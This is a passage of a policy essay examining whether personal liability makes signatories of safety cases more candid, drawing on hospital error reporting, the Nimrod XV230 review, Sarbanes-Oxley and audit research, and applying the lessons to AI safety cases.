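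Unal and Intepeler (2020) replaced a written error-reporting system in the children's wards of a Turkish hospital with an anonymous online one (*Medical error reporting software program development and its impact on pediatric units*). The rate of medication error reports rose by 234%. Anonymity would have reduced the fear of blame, but the new system was also online and the researchers had visited every ward to introduce it, so nobody can tell how much each of these contributed.

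As in Denmark, a higher count could also mean that staff made more errors. Errors in an emergency department are unlikely to have grown sixfold in three years, so most of that rise must come from increased reporting. We can be less confident about smaller changes, and neither study had a comparison group of similar wards that kept the old system.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence to strict standards, found only four studies good enough to include in its 2012 review, *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care*. It concluded that these were too limited to support any advice to hospitals on how to get staff to report more. The two studies above came later or fell outside the review, and their designs would not have changed its conclusion much.

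### Michigan: openness first, then fewer claims

A few places have reduced liability, or at least the number of lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating injuries itself and telling patients what it found. If it judged that the care had been unreasonable, it apologised and offered compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Otherwise it explained why it considered the care reasonable and, if necessary, defended itself in court.

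Allen Kachalia and colleagues studied the hospital's programme in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). After it began, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and admissions, a drop of 36%. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, a drop of 65%. The hospital also settled claims faster and spent less on them. They warn that the programme may not have caused all of this, since malpractice claims were also falling across Michigan in the later years of the study.

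The Michigan hospital chose to disclose errors while ordinary malpractice law still applied, and claims fell afterwards. People often cite it as proof that reducing liability makes doctors candid, but the candour came first. The study supports the view that candour need not increase an organisation's liability, which is useful for an AI company whose lawyers assume that every admission will end up in a claim. Kachalia and colleagues counted claims and costs, not the errors staff reported, so their results don't show whether reporting changed.

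Michigan's doctors were also unusually well protected to start with. The university employed them, insured them through its own company and often accepted legal responsibility on their behalf. An AI company could do something similar by promising to pay the damages and legal costs of the person who signs its safety case. That would remove much of her financial reason to fear writing a frank paragraph, but also a false one.

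The patients in Michigan had also already been hurt, and many would have suspected that something had gone wrong. An explanation and an offer of compensation may then be the cheapest way for a hospital to prevent a legal claim. An AI company deciding what to disclose before a release has no such claims to prevent yet.

### New Zealand: no lawsuits, and still few reports

Since 1974, a public fund in New Zealand has compensated people injured in accidents, including many injured by medical treatment. In exchange, they cannot sue for compensatory damages. Until 2005, some patients had to show that a health professional had made an error, so a claim could amount to an accusation. Parliament then removed that requirement, and the fund now covers "treatment injury" regardless of fault.

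If fear of being sued were the main reason for silence, New Zealand's hospitals should have been very open. In *Adverse events in New Zealand public hospitals I* (2002), Peter Davis and colleagues reviewed patient records from 1998 and found an injury linked to health care in 12.9% of admissions. Nationally, this would mean tens of thousands of cases a year, though most were not serious and many were not preventable. The first national report on serious and sentinel events, for 2006–07, listed 182. The definitions differ too much to calculate a reporting rate from these numbers, but the gap is so large that hospitals were very unlikely to be reporting everything they should have.

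Over the next three years the number of reported events roughly doubled, although the compensation rules, and therefore liability, stayed the same. During that time the government began asking hospitals for the figures and publishing them every year, and hospitals were getting better at recognising what to include.

Liability may still matter, for two reasons. Nobody has comparable figures from before 1974, so reporting could have been even lower under the old law. New Zealand also abolished only one kind of liability. Patients can still complain to an independent commissioner, a tribunal can discipline doctors, and prosecutors can charge them with manslaughter. Until 1997 ordinary carelessness was enough for a manslaughter conviction, and several health professionals were prosecuted on that basis before parliament raised the threshold to a "major departure" from the expected standard. No-fault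 compensation protected doctors' savings but left their careers at risk, so it did not remove the threats that matter most to somebody deciding whether to report her own error.

Thomas Gallagher and colleagues surveyed more than 2,600 doctors in *US and Canadian Physicians' Attitudes and Experiences Regarding Disclosing Errors to Patients* (2006). Canadian doctors face far fewer malpractice suits, yet the two groups reported similar attitudes to disclosure and similar experience of it. The survey again relies on self-reports, and it concerns telling patients rather than hospitals. But together with the evidence from New Zealand, it casts doubt on whether reducing liability alone does much to increase candour in hospitals.

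### Japan: more reports despite the threat of prosecution

Evidence from Japan suggests that the threat of punishment does not always stop people from reporting errors. Japan often deals with fatal medical errors through the criminal courts. Starkey and Maeda (2010), in *Doctor as criminal*, counted the patient deaths that came to the attention of the police between 1998 and 2008. Reports by doctors rose by about 19 a year on average, even though doctors could be prosecuted as a result, while reports by relatives and others showed no significant increase.

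Staying silent had also become risky for doctors. Japanese doctors must report unnatural deaths to the police within 24 hours. In 1999 a patient at a Tokyo hospital died after a nurse injected disinfectant by mistake, and prosecutors charged the hospital's director over the failure to report the death. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2004. The case gave doctors a strong reason to report even when they feared the consequences, but the yearly counts can't prove that it caused the rise, because newspapers were also paying much more attention to medical errors in those years.

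A death is hard to conceal, however, because the family knows about it and somebody has to sign a certificate, so Japanese doctors could expect that an unreported death might be discovered anyway. An AI signatory faces similar pressure to report only over test results that her engineers might reveal.

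## The Nimrod safety case: unresolved hazards kept from the people who signed

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received fire and smoke warnings almost simultaneously. They turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the part of the fuselage that was on fire, and it had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

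The year before the crash, the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the Nimrod, which rated the hazard that killed the crew as "Tolerable". The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out how that had happened. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he found that the company that wrote most of the safety case had left a large share of the hazards unresolved and had deliberately not told the people who signed it off.

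### Three organisations, one safety case

The Nimrod had been in service since 1969, but the ministry did not make safety cases compulsory for military aircraft until September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started in 2001. BAE Systems, the defence company that had inherited the design, did the first two phases, listing the hazards and then showing how each was controlled. A unit within the ministry, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, managed the contract and did the third phase, deciding what to do about any remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

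BAE was therefore assessing its predecessors' work. The executive summary of the Review, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the accident to three design flaws. The manufacturer fitted a duct carrying very hot air between the engines in about 1969, added a branch to the duct in about 1979, and fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989. Fuel overflowing during refuelling could then run down to a pipe at about 400 degrees. An AI company that writes the safety case for its own model has the same conflict of interest, though Haddon-Cave's summary does not suggest that anyone at BAE was protecting the old designs.

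The people who knew the Nimrod best did not help to write its safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, had contributed to the document and that very few people there knew it existed. BAE took four years to produce it and charged several hundred thousand pounds.

### What BAE said at the handover

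When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" (not fully dealt with) and 30% "Unclassified" (not assigned a risk category). At least one hazard was both, so the total share left unfinished was somewhere between 40% and 70%. For many of these hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for "further work".

At the handover meetings, BAE's managers gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that the job was properly complete and ready to sign off. Haddon-Cave found that this was misleading and that BAE had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ had sent somebody inadequately briefed, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the sign-off as taking place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without having read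 any of the reports, contrary to the regulations. The project team also signed without having read them carefully.

So BAE hid the scale of the problem, but a careful reader could apparently have discovered it. Haddon-Cave would hardly have blamed the project team for not reading the reports if there had been nothing in them to find. This matters for any rule that requires disclosure. An AI company could describe the 40 unexplained runs in an appendix, leave them off the slides and tell the signatory that testing is complete. The company would have disclosed the runs, but she might still sign without knowing about them.

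### How a catastrophic hazard became "Tolerable"

Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was the one that mattered. BAE did not assess it properly and left it open and unclassified, so it was a known gap, at least on paper.

Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable". This seems to conflict with Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE left H73 unclassified. The meeting may have estimated how likely the explosion was without giving the hazard a final risk category, or the grade may have been provisional.

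In November 2004 the hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but that nobody went back to the safety case to ask what it meant for the rest of the fleet. The project team then worked through the risks BAE had left unresolved and classified hazard H73 as "Tolerable", on a basis Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate.

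Between BAE's entry and the project team's, nobody seems to have learned anything reassuring about the duct. The only new evidence, the burst on XV227, was alarming. Yet where BAE had admitted that the work was unfinished, the project team judged the risk acceptable, and anyone who read only the final version would not have known there had been a gap. Something similar could happen to the password result if each person who summarises it drops a qualification.

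Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk, that the ministry would have dealt with it, and that the crew would have lived. The first claim is well supported, since H73 was already on the list. The second is less certain, because the ministry had ignored warnings before. In 1998 a review team reported that the Nimrod force was overstretched and asked for "highly attentive" management. Officials dismissed its concerns as emotive comment at "crew-room level". But a complaint about staffing is much easier to dismiss than a specific warning in a safety case that fuel can reach a 400-degree pipe, so he is probably right about this too.

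### Motives other than fear

Haddon-Cave gives most weight to complacency as an explanation. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case only recorded what everybody already knew, and an open hazard meant only that some paperwork was unfinished.

This accounts well for the people who signed without reading. It explains less well why BAE withheld the figures, because people have little reason to hide a number they think is unimportant. BAE's managers must have expected the customer to care. Haddon-Cave says that BAE planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners, and that its conduct raised questions about the company's ethical culture. Judging by the dates, delay may have been part of the reason. In June 2003 Baber signed a progress report saying that the second phase would finish by 31 January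 2004, but he also recalled a meeting in August where people were still categorising hazards. A contractor that is running late and has a customer willing to sign has an obvious reason to present the work as finished.

The ministry's motives had more to do with money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while supporting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that to get ahead you once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 you had to be "on top of your budget". Colleagues described the scale of Baber's job as "awesome". His head of air vehicle, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, was busy negotiating support contracts, so the safety case fell to a safety manager, Frank Walsh, who had too little supervision.

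Baber did show some concern for safety. In December 2004, when officials were discussing whether to abolish an airworthiness committee, he argued successfully for keeping it. Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure on Baber and Eagles partly explained their failures, but he did not think it excused them.

Auditors also gave the team little reason to worry. In February 2004 auditors called its safety management system "comprehensive and robust", and in September 2005 auditors praised its management of the data in its electronic hazard log. But they were checking whether the team followed its procedures, and a team can do that and still put a catastrophic hazard in the wrong category.

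### What the signatories stood to lose

This list of motives does not include fear of punishment. The signatories did have some personal responsibility. Baber held a letter of delegation, dated 26 November 2003, that made him answerable for the Nimrod's airworthiness. But the letter covered airworthiness only in the last of its 31 paragraphs, and it heavily emphasised delivering the ministry's programme of organisational change. Ordinary criminal law and military discipline also applied in principle. These responsibilities were weaker than the personal liability that people propose for AI signatories, and nothing in Haddon-Cave's account suggests that they led anyone to keep quiet.

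The Nimrod case therefore shows that people will conceal gaps in a safety case even when personal liability is weak. Anyone who argues that AI signatories will be candid if nobody threatens them has to explain why BAE's managers were not. But the case does not show that the threat of liability would have made those managers candid, or that it would have done no harm. It concerns one aircraft, we have no similar safety case written under stricter rules to compare it with, and we know what happened only because the aircraft caught fire and an inquiry followed.

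In the Nimrod case, BAE knew about the unresolved hazards, but the signatories who accepted its work for the ministry did not. This differs from the example of the 40 runs, where the signatory knows about the problem and must decide whether to tell a reviewer. Threatening the Nimrod signatories with personal liability would not have given BAE a direct reason to disclose the hazards. It might have given the signatories a reason to read the reports and ask how many hazards were still open, and BAE would then have had to answer truthfully or lie outright.

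Whether it had that effect would depend on the kind of liability. Knowledge liability would have favoured QinetiQ's signatory, who had read none of the reports and so knew of no danger. Statement liability could have applied to the same person, because signing off work implies having checked it. But that would depend on the wording, and ministry procedures have allowed some signatories to vouch for a document only as far as they know. BAE's managers might also have escaped statement liability if it covered only signed documents, because they misled their customer largely through the impression they gave in meetings.

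### The Chief Engineer's reviews

During the 1990s, the RAF's Chief Engineer held regular reviews at which the senior officers in charge of each type of aircraft had to justify its airworthiness in person. He cross-examined them himself. One former official recalled that you would "get skinned alive" if you did not know exactly what was happening to your fleet. The ministry abolished the Chief Engineer's post in 2000, and the reviews ended.

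Under this arrangement an officer got into trouble for not knowing, which is nearly the reverse of knowledge liability, and this happened before an accident instead of after one. The punishment was humiliation and perhaps a damaged career, with no court involved. This seems a promising model for an AI company. A sceptical expert could ask the signatory what her engineers had failed to explain, and hold it against her if she did not know.

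Haddon-Cave thought the reviews rigorous and highly effective, but the evidence is mostly participants' recollections, and the Nimrod itself is a counterexample. All three design flaws were in place by about 1989 and were still there after the reviews of the 1990s. An officer who is afraid of looking ignorant will learn what his staff know about the aircraft, but he can't report a danger that none of them has looked for.

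### Apologies, and ten names

BAE's response, published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, accepted "full responsibility" and apologised "unreservedly" for what it described as a number of failings in how the company had applied its internal processes and procedures. That is a serious admission, but less serious than admitting that managers had deliberately kept the number of open hazards from a customer.

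Baber had already conceded at the inquest, Army Technology reported, that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault. He called the position of the fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw". Bob Ainsworth, the defence secretary, apologised on behalf of the ministry and the RAF in a statement carried by WiredGov on the day the Review came out.

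Haddon-Cave criticised ten people individually. Three had worked on the safety case at BAE, three in the project team and two at QinetiQ. The other two were a general and an air chief marshal who had run the logistics organisation during the cuts. Haddon-Cave was wary of blaming only the people nearest the accident. In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, he warned how easy it is to blame whoever was holding the screwdriver or the clipboard.

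Public criticism of this kind can end a career, but if the fuel had never reached the pipe, most of the ten people criticised would probably have retired without anyone asking about hazard H73.

### Commanders who answer for risk to life

Haddon-Cave thought the ministry had spread responsibility so widely that risk had been "orphaned", with "everyone involved but no-one responsible". He wanted safety cases brought in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe and concentrate on what could go wrong. In December 2009 Ainsworth told parliament how the government would respond, and a summary in UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists a new military aviation authority first. The authority's rules still use the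 term "safety case".

The ministry then introduced duty holders, named commanders who are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. At the lowest of three levels, a delivery duty holder is typically a station commander. An operating duty holder is a more senior officer above several station commanders, and the senior duty holder is usually the head of the service. Each must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A commander who cannot make a risk tolerable must pass it to the next level or stop the flying. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that the people accountable for the risk must use a safety case to show how they manage it.

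This differs from the Nimrod arrangement in ways that should help candour. The accountable person commands the crews who will die if the safety case is wrong, and gains little if a contractor finishes on time. It is also easier to honestly accept a stated risk than to certify that an aircraft is safe, because the document can record an open hazard as one the commander has knowingly accepted. A duty holder who hears bad news can pass it upwards, whereas an AI signatory who can only sign or block the launch has more reason to hope she isn't told.

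There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A duty holder who accepts a hazard faces something like knowledge liability, so she may hint to her staff that she prefers reports with few unresolved hazards. She may also refuse risks that the armed forces need to take, or pass every hazard up to the senior duty holder, who then has more warnings than anyone could read.

The evidence on which of these happens is thin. The most informative source is the authority's own manual. It reports that audits found that people in military aviation poorly understood how to develop and use a robust safety case, because nobody had defined it well. Too often a safety case was a store of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim of safety. The teams that buy and support equipment had often led the work, rather than the commanders. The authority commissioned a research study, which reported in October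 2016, and changed its rules and guidance as a result. The ministry's decision to make commanders personally accountable had not by itself given them the information they needed. Years later, many were probably still relying on safety cases that other people had put together and that did not explain much.

The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reviews what the authority had done about each recommendation by 2012, but a ministry can carry out every recommendation without its commanders becoming any more candid. In September 2026, on the twentieth anniversary of the accident, DE&S's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* said that professional challenge and individual responsibility had become part of everyday work in defence equipment, though this was the organisation describing itself on a day of remembrance. In the same article, DE&S's director of engineering,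 Stephen Wilcock, who took charge of engineering at Kinloss after the accident, warned that "significant resource challenges", the same kind of pressure the Nimrod team had faced, must not distract staff from safety.

A proper test would count the hazards that duty holders recorded as unresolved, the hazards they passed upwards and the times they halted flying, and compare these counts with the years before the change. The annual reports of the Defence Safety Authority, the Military Aviation Authority's parent body, would be a natural place to publish them. The figures would be as hard to interpret as Denmark's incident reports, since duty holders may pass more hazards upwards because they have become more honest, because their aircraft have become more dangerous, or because they want someone else to be accountable for the decision.

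## Sarbanes-Oxley: executives who certify their controls and must disclose weaknesses

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. The Act tries to avoid the problem of Britain's duty holders, who were accountable but often poorly informed. It makes executives certify the company's accounts and also certify that they have a working system for hearing about problems. They must disclose weaknesses in that system, so researchers can compare companies that admitted a weakness with others that kept quiet. The Act applies to companies that sell shares to the American public, including any AI company that does so.

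### What executives sign, and what the company reports

Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. Under the text in the U.S. Code, each must confirm that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission.

On its own, that phrase would reward an executive who asked no questions, like QinetiQ's signatory in the Nimrod case. So the executives must also certify that they designed the company's internal controls to bring important information to them, and that they have evaluated those controls within the past 90 days. Internal controls are the checks that keep the accounts accurate, such as a rule that a second person approves large payments. The executives must also have told the auditors and the board's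 audit committee about every significant deficiency they know of. An AI version would require the signatory to certify that her engineers have a reliable way to tell her about results like the 40 runs, which would make it harder for her to plead that nobody told her.

Section 906 requires a similar certification and adds criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. This statement liability covers only lies, so an executive who makes an honest mistake or openly describes a problem commits no crime under section 906.

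The difficulty is proving what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. In 2005 a jury acquitted him, although several of his former finance chiefs testified that he had known about the company's accounting fraud.

Section 404 requires the company to assess in its annual report whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. The outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls, though the U.S. Code exempts smaller companies and many newly listed ones from this audit requirement, but not from making their own assessment. A company that finds a "material weakness" cannot call its controls effective. A material weakness is a defect that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error getting into the accounts and staying there, even if nobody has found one. Reporting a material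 weakness is therefore close to disclosing a known gap, because the accounts may be right but the company can't show that its system would have caught a mistake.

The annual report that executives certify includes the company's own assessment of its controls. Nearly all the useful research is about that assessment rather than the personal certification, because Section 302 took effect for every listed company within weeks of the act, leaving no similar group of executives who did not have to certify for comparison.

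Section 304 comes closer to outcome liability. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must pay back any bonuses and profits from selling the company's shares that they received in the 12 months after the faulty report. A federal appeals court decided in 2016 that this applies even if someone else committed the misconduct. Because executives must repay the money only if the company is required to publish a correction, they have a financial reason to argue that an error is too small to need one.

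### Weaknesses that companies reported too late

When a company reports that its controls are effective, an outsider usually can't tell whether it is right. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) therefore examined companies that later restated their accounts (published corrected versions) and whose errors were linked to weak controls. Every company in the sample had a weakness to report. It found that only 32.4% reported one while the accounts were wrong. The others told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed. The share that reported weaknesses also fell over time.

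Some of those companies probably didn't know about their weaknesses, so the 67.6% includes both known and unexamined ones. A weakness is much easier to recognise once it has caused an error, and a company that has just corrected its accounts can hardly claim that its controls worked.

Rice and Weber tried to separate finding weaknesses from disclosing them, and concluded that incentives affect both. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, were larger, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if they were in financial trouble, had reported problems before, or had recently changed their managers or auditor.

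Several of these patterns would be worrying in an AI company. For example, a company that needs investors to pay for its next model resembles the companies that kept quiet. But a newly appointed signatory may be unusually candid, because she can say she inherited a weakness. Companies whose auditors put in more effort also reported more weaknesses, as we would expect if nobody had looked for many of the unreported ones.

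### What happened to companies that had spoken up

If the law worked as Congress intended, companies that hid weaknesses in their controls should have been penalized when their accounting errors came out. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015) found no evidence of such penalties in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*. Companies that had disclosed their weaknesses early generally fared worse than those that hid them.

The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* covers 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Of these, 134 had reported a material weakness before the restatement, and another 314 acknowledged one only afterwards. The remaining 211 never explicitly admitted a weakness, and some may not have had one, since a company can misread an accounting rule despite good controls. Excluding those 211, 30% of the companies had reported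 a weakness before restating, close to the 32.4% in the earlier study.

Rice and colleagues then compared how the two groups fared after restating, adjusting for the size of the error, how long it had lasted and how the share price reacted. Early reporters were about 6% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the act, though the evidence for this result was the weakest. They were also 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action by shareholders, 15 to 26% more likely to lose their chief executive or finance chief within a year, and 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors. The pattern persisted among companies with signs of deliberate misreporting, where a regulator should have had most reason to punish silence.

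The association's press release does not state whether these figures are percentages or percentage points, but they are almost certainly percentage points. If 20% of companies would have faced a class action anyway, a 10% increase would raise that to only 22%, whereas an increase of 10 percentage points would raise it to 30%. With only 134 early reporters, the researchers could not have distinguished a two-point gap from chance.

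Their explanation is that disclosure makes it hard for managers to claim later that they were unaware of the problem. This matters because investors who sue for securities fraud must prove intent. Weber says in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, an article from his own UConn School of Business, that the SEC also has an easier case against managers who admitted in advance that something was wrong than against those who say the problem caught them off guard.

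A prosecutor could use the signatory's paragraph about the 40 runs in the same way. Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives liable for false statements, but in practice the companies in this study seem to have faced something closer to knowledge liability.

The results may have other explanations. Companies in financial trouble were more likely to report weaknesses, and they may also be more likely to be sued and to replace their managers, in ways that the researchers' adjustments don't fully capture. The biggest difference was in management turnover, which isn't a legal penalty. A board may be right to dismiss a finance chief who knew the controls were weak but had not fixed them before the accounts went wrong. The results are therefore better evidence of a threat to executives' careers than of a threat from regulators.

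A more basic limit is that the sample contains only companies that restated their accounts. It leaves out any company that admitted a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate, though such a company may have benefited most from being candid. Suppose a company that hides a weakness has a 10% chance of having to restate, and a 20% chance of being sued if it does. Its overall chance of being sued is 2%. If admitting the weakness leads the company to fix it, the chance of a restatement might fall to 5%. Even if the chance of a lawsuit after a restatement then rose to 30%, the overall chance would be 1.5%, lower than if the company had hidden the weakness.

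These numbers are invented, but companies often do fix weaknesses after disclosing them. Lawrence Cunningham's testimony to a congressional committee, *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), cites an early study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Within a year, 59% had corrected them, though 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. For an AI signatory, the choice would likewise depend on whether disclosing the 40 runs makes somebody more likely to find the cause. If nobody can find it, she has created evidence against herself without making the accident less likely.

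Rice and colleagues want regulators to punish companies that fail to report weaknesses, but concede that this is difficult because deciding whether controls are effective takes so much judgement. Stricter enforcement would make silence riskier without making candour any safer. Denmark's aviation law penalised failure to report and also made reporting safer.

Weber did offer one reason to think that fear can help. Companies were reporting fewer weaknesses than in the years just after the act, when people still remembered seeing executives in handcuffs. Fear may have made companies more forthcoming at first and then faded. But controls may also have improved after a few rounds of checks, and he did not test which explanation was right.

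### What the admissions were worth to investors

Fraud came to light more often after companies reported a control weakness, which suggests that these disclosures gave investors useful information. Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis examined about 14,000 auditors' opinions on internal controls, of which some 1,500 reported a material weakness, and looked for fraud revealed within three years. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning of corporate fraud* (2017) puts the rate of fraud revelations after a reported weakness at 80 to 90% above the general rate.

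The auditors' reports were an informative but weak warning of fraud. Auditors had reported a weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds (28%) were discovered, and only about 2% of the weakness reports were followed by the discovery of a fraud. In three quarters of the 36 cases, the fraud was already under way but undetected when the auditor reported the weakness. The auditors' admission that the controls were weak was useful even though they could not say what had gone wrong. A signatory who writes that nobody can explain the 40 runs would be giving her readers the same kind of information.

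The legal actions named the chief executive in 111 of the 127 fraud cases and the finance chief in 108. These are the two people who must sign the personal certification, so the requirement doesn't stop every executive who is willing to commit fraud. It may have stopped others, who would not appear in these figures.

More recent figures suggest that early warnings are still rare. Lawrence Cunningham quotes a Center for Audit Quality finding that in 2013–2022 only 8 to 26% of the control reports before a material restatement identified the accounting issue that later needed correcting. In 50 to 60% of cases, the company identified it only afterwards. These percentages cannot be compared directly with Rice and Weber's 32.4%, because naming the right issue is a harder test than reporting any weakness, but they make it unlikely that the problem disappeared as companies got used to the law. Companies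 disclosed 479 restatements in 2024, 10% more than in 2023 but far below the 2006 peak of 1,788.

Lawrence Cunningham wants Congress to relax the auditor's part of section 404 for companies with low revenue. He argues that the act led companies to design controls that are easy to audit instead of controls that work. According to practitioners, documenting controls sometimes left audit teams with less time for the difficult accounting judgements that cause restatements. Feakins and colleagues make much the same complaint about AI safety cases when they warn of "paper safety". Cunningham would give more weight to executives' personal certifications, partly because executives are more often the wrongdoers than auditors are. The fraud figures support that premise, but they don't show that certification makes executives honest.

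His own numbers are also evidence that liability doesn't silence everybody. The share of companies whose management judged its own controls ineffective rose from 16.5% in 2007 to 23.9% in 2014 and has since stayed in the low 20s. Among companies exempt from the auditor's check, it has been around 40% in recent years. These are mostly small companies, many of which can't afford a proper finance department, and their investors may expect the admission. In all these cases, executives personally certify the same reports that disclose the weak controls. Perhaps an admission becomes less frightening once many competitors have made it, though it may also be less informative by then.

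### Whether jurors punish auditors for flagging a difficult judgement

How candid signatories are will depend on how they expect a jury to react, which auditing researchers have tested in experiments. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have had to describe "critical audit matters", the parts of an audit that involved especially difficult, subjective or complex judgement. A typical example is the value of a business that the company has bought. The auditor can still approve the accounts, just as a safety case can argue for release while describing a result that was hard to interpret. Auditors worried that these descriptions would be used against them in court.

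Steven Kachelmeier, Jaime Schmidt and Kristen Valentine found the opposite in experiments described in the University of Texas at Austin's *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016). They showed practising lawyers, financial analysts and investors mock audit reports with and without such a paragraph. Readers had less confidence in the area the auditor flagged, but not in the accounts as a whole. They also held the auditor less responsible for an error in a flagged area than for one elsewhere. Kachelmeier compared the paragraph to a warning label that shifts some of the risk to the user.

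*The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) reports a different result with jurors. When a company has followed a precise accounting rule, jurors tend to excuse the auditor because the rule left little choice. A critical audit matter weakens that excuse by drawing attention to the auditor's judgement, and it made negligence verdicts more likely. A vague accounting rule had a similar effect.

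The two findings may not conflict. In the Texas experiments the paragraph warned readers about an error, while in the other study it removed a protection for the auditor. Someone who signs an AI safety case has no settled standard to point to, so she loses less of this protection by describing the 40 runs, and the warning effect may matter more to her. This is a guess based on experiments about auditors, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI safety cases.

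In *The Importance of Clarification of Auditors' Responsibilities*, jurors judged auditors more negligent when the audit report included a related critical audit matter, but explaining "reasonable assurance" in the report reduced this effect. International standards require auditors to explain that the term means a high level of confidence, not a guarantee, while the American regulator decided not to include this explanation. A similar explanation would be easy to add to AI safety cases, so that readers know the signatory is not promising that the model will never break into a system.

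An auditor who has disclosed a matter once may find it risky to stop disclosing it. *Juror Perceptions of Auditor Liability after a Critical Audit Matter is Removed* describes an experiment with 336 people eligible for US jury service. The researchers varied whether the auditor kept or dropped an earlier critical audit matter in the year of the error, and whether the auditor had first reported it one year or several years before. Participants were more likely to find the auditor negligent if the matter had been dropped. A signatory who mentions the password result in one safety case may therefore feel obliged to mention it in every later one, even for models that no longer show the behaviour. She might foresee this and not mention it the first time.

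Research on companies that may not survive also suggests that disclosure protects auditors. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* reports that people blamed the auditor less for a bad outcome when the audit report had included a relevant critical audit matter. They assumed that the auditor had done what was necessary to deal with the risk. An empty paragraph might produce the same assumption, so a signatory could try to protect herself by listing every conceivable worry. That would hide the 40 runs among 50 items that nobody thinks are important.

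The participants in these experiments judged invented cases. A real jury hears both sides' lawyers and deliberates for days, and most lawsuits against auditors settle before reaching a jury. An auditor who flags a difficult item is usually describing someone else's estimate, whereas someone who signs an AI safety case is describing a gap in their own employer's understanding of its product. The experiments are still useful because they contradict the assumption that a frank paragraph always worsens the writer's legal position.

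### Auditors who sign in their own names

The effect of the personal signature itself is easier to study in auditing than under section 302, because countries began requiring it at different times. Britain has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name since financial years ending in April 2009. Before that, the partner signed only the firm's name.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the change, and with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In the first year, auditors issued significantly more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring candour. Companies also had lower abnormal accruals (differences between profit and cash that their business doesn't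 explain), which can be a sign of manipulation, and were less likely to narrowly reach an earnings target. Audit fees rose.

Under the Companies Act 2006, a British audit partner who signs a report takes on no extra civil liability. The same act did make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly cause an audit report to be misleading. The improvement in British audits is therefore not clear evidence that personal liability makes auditors more candid. It could have come from partners' concern for their reputations, from the new crime, or from both. Neither makes partners liable for outcomes, and neither gives them a reason to leave out a reservation.

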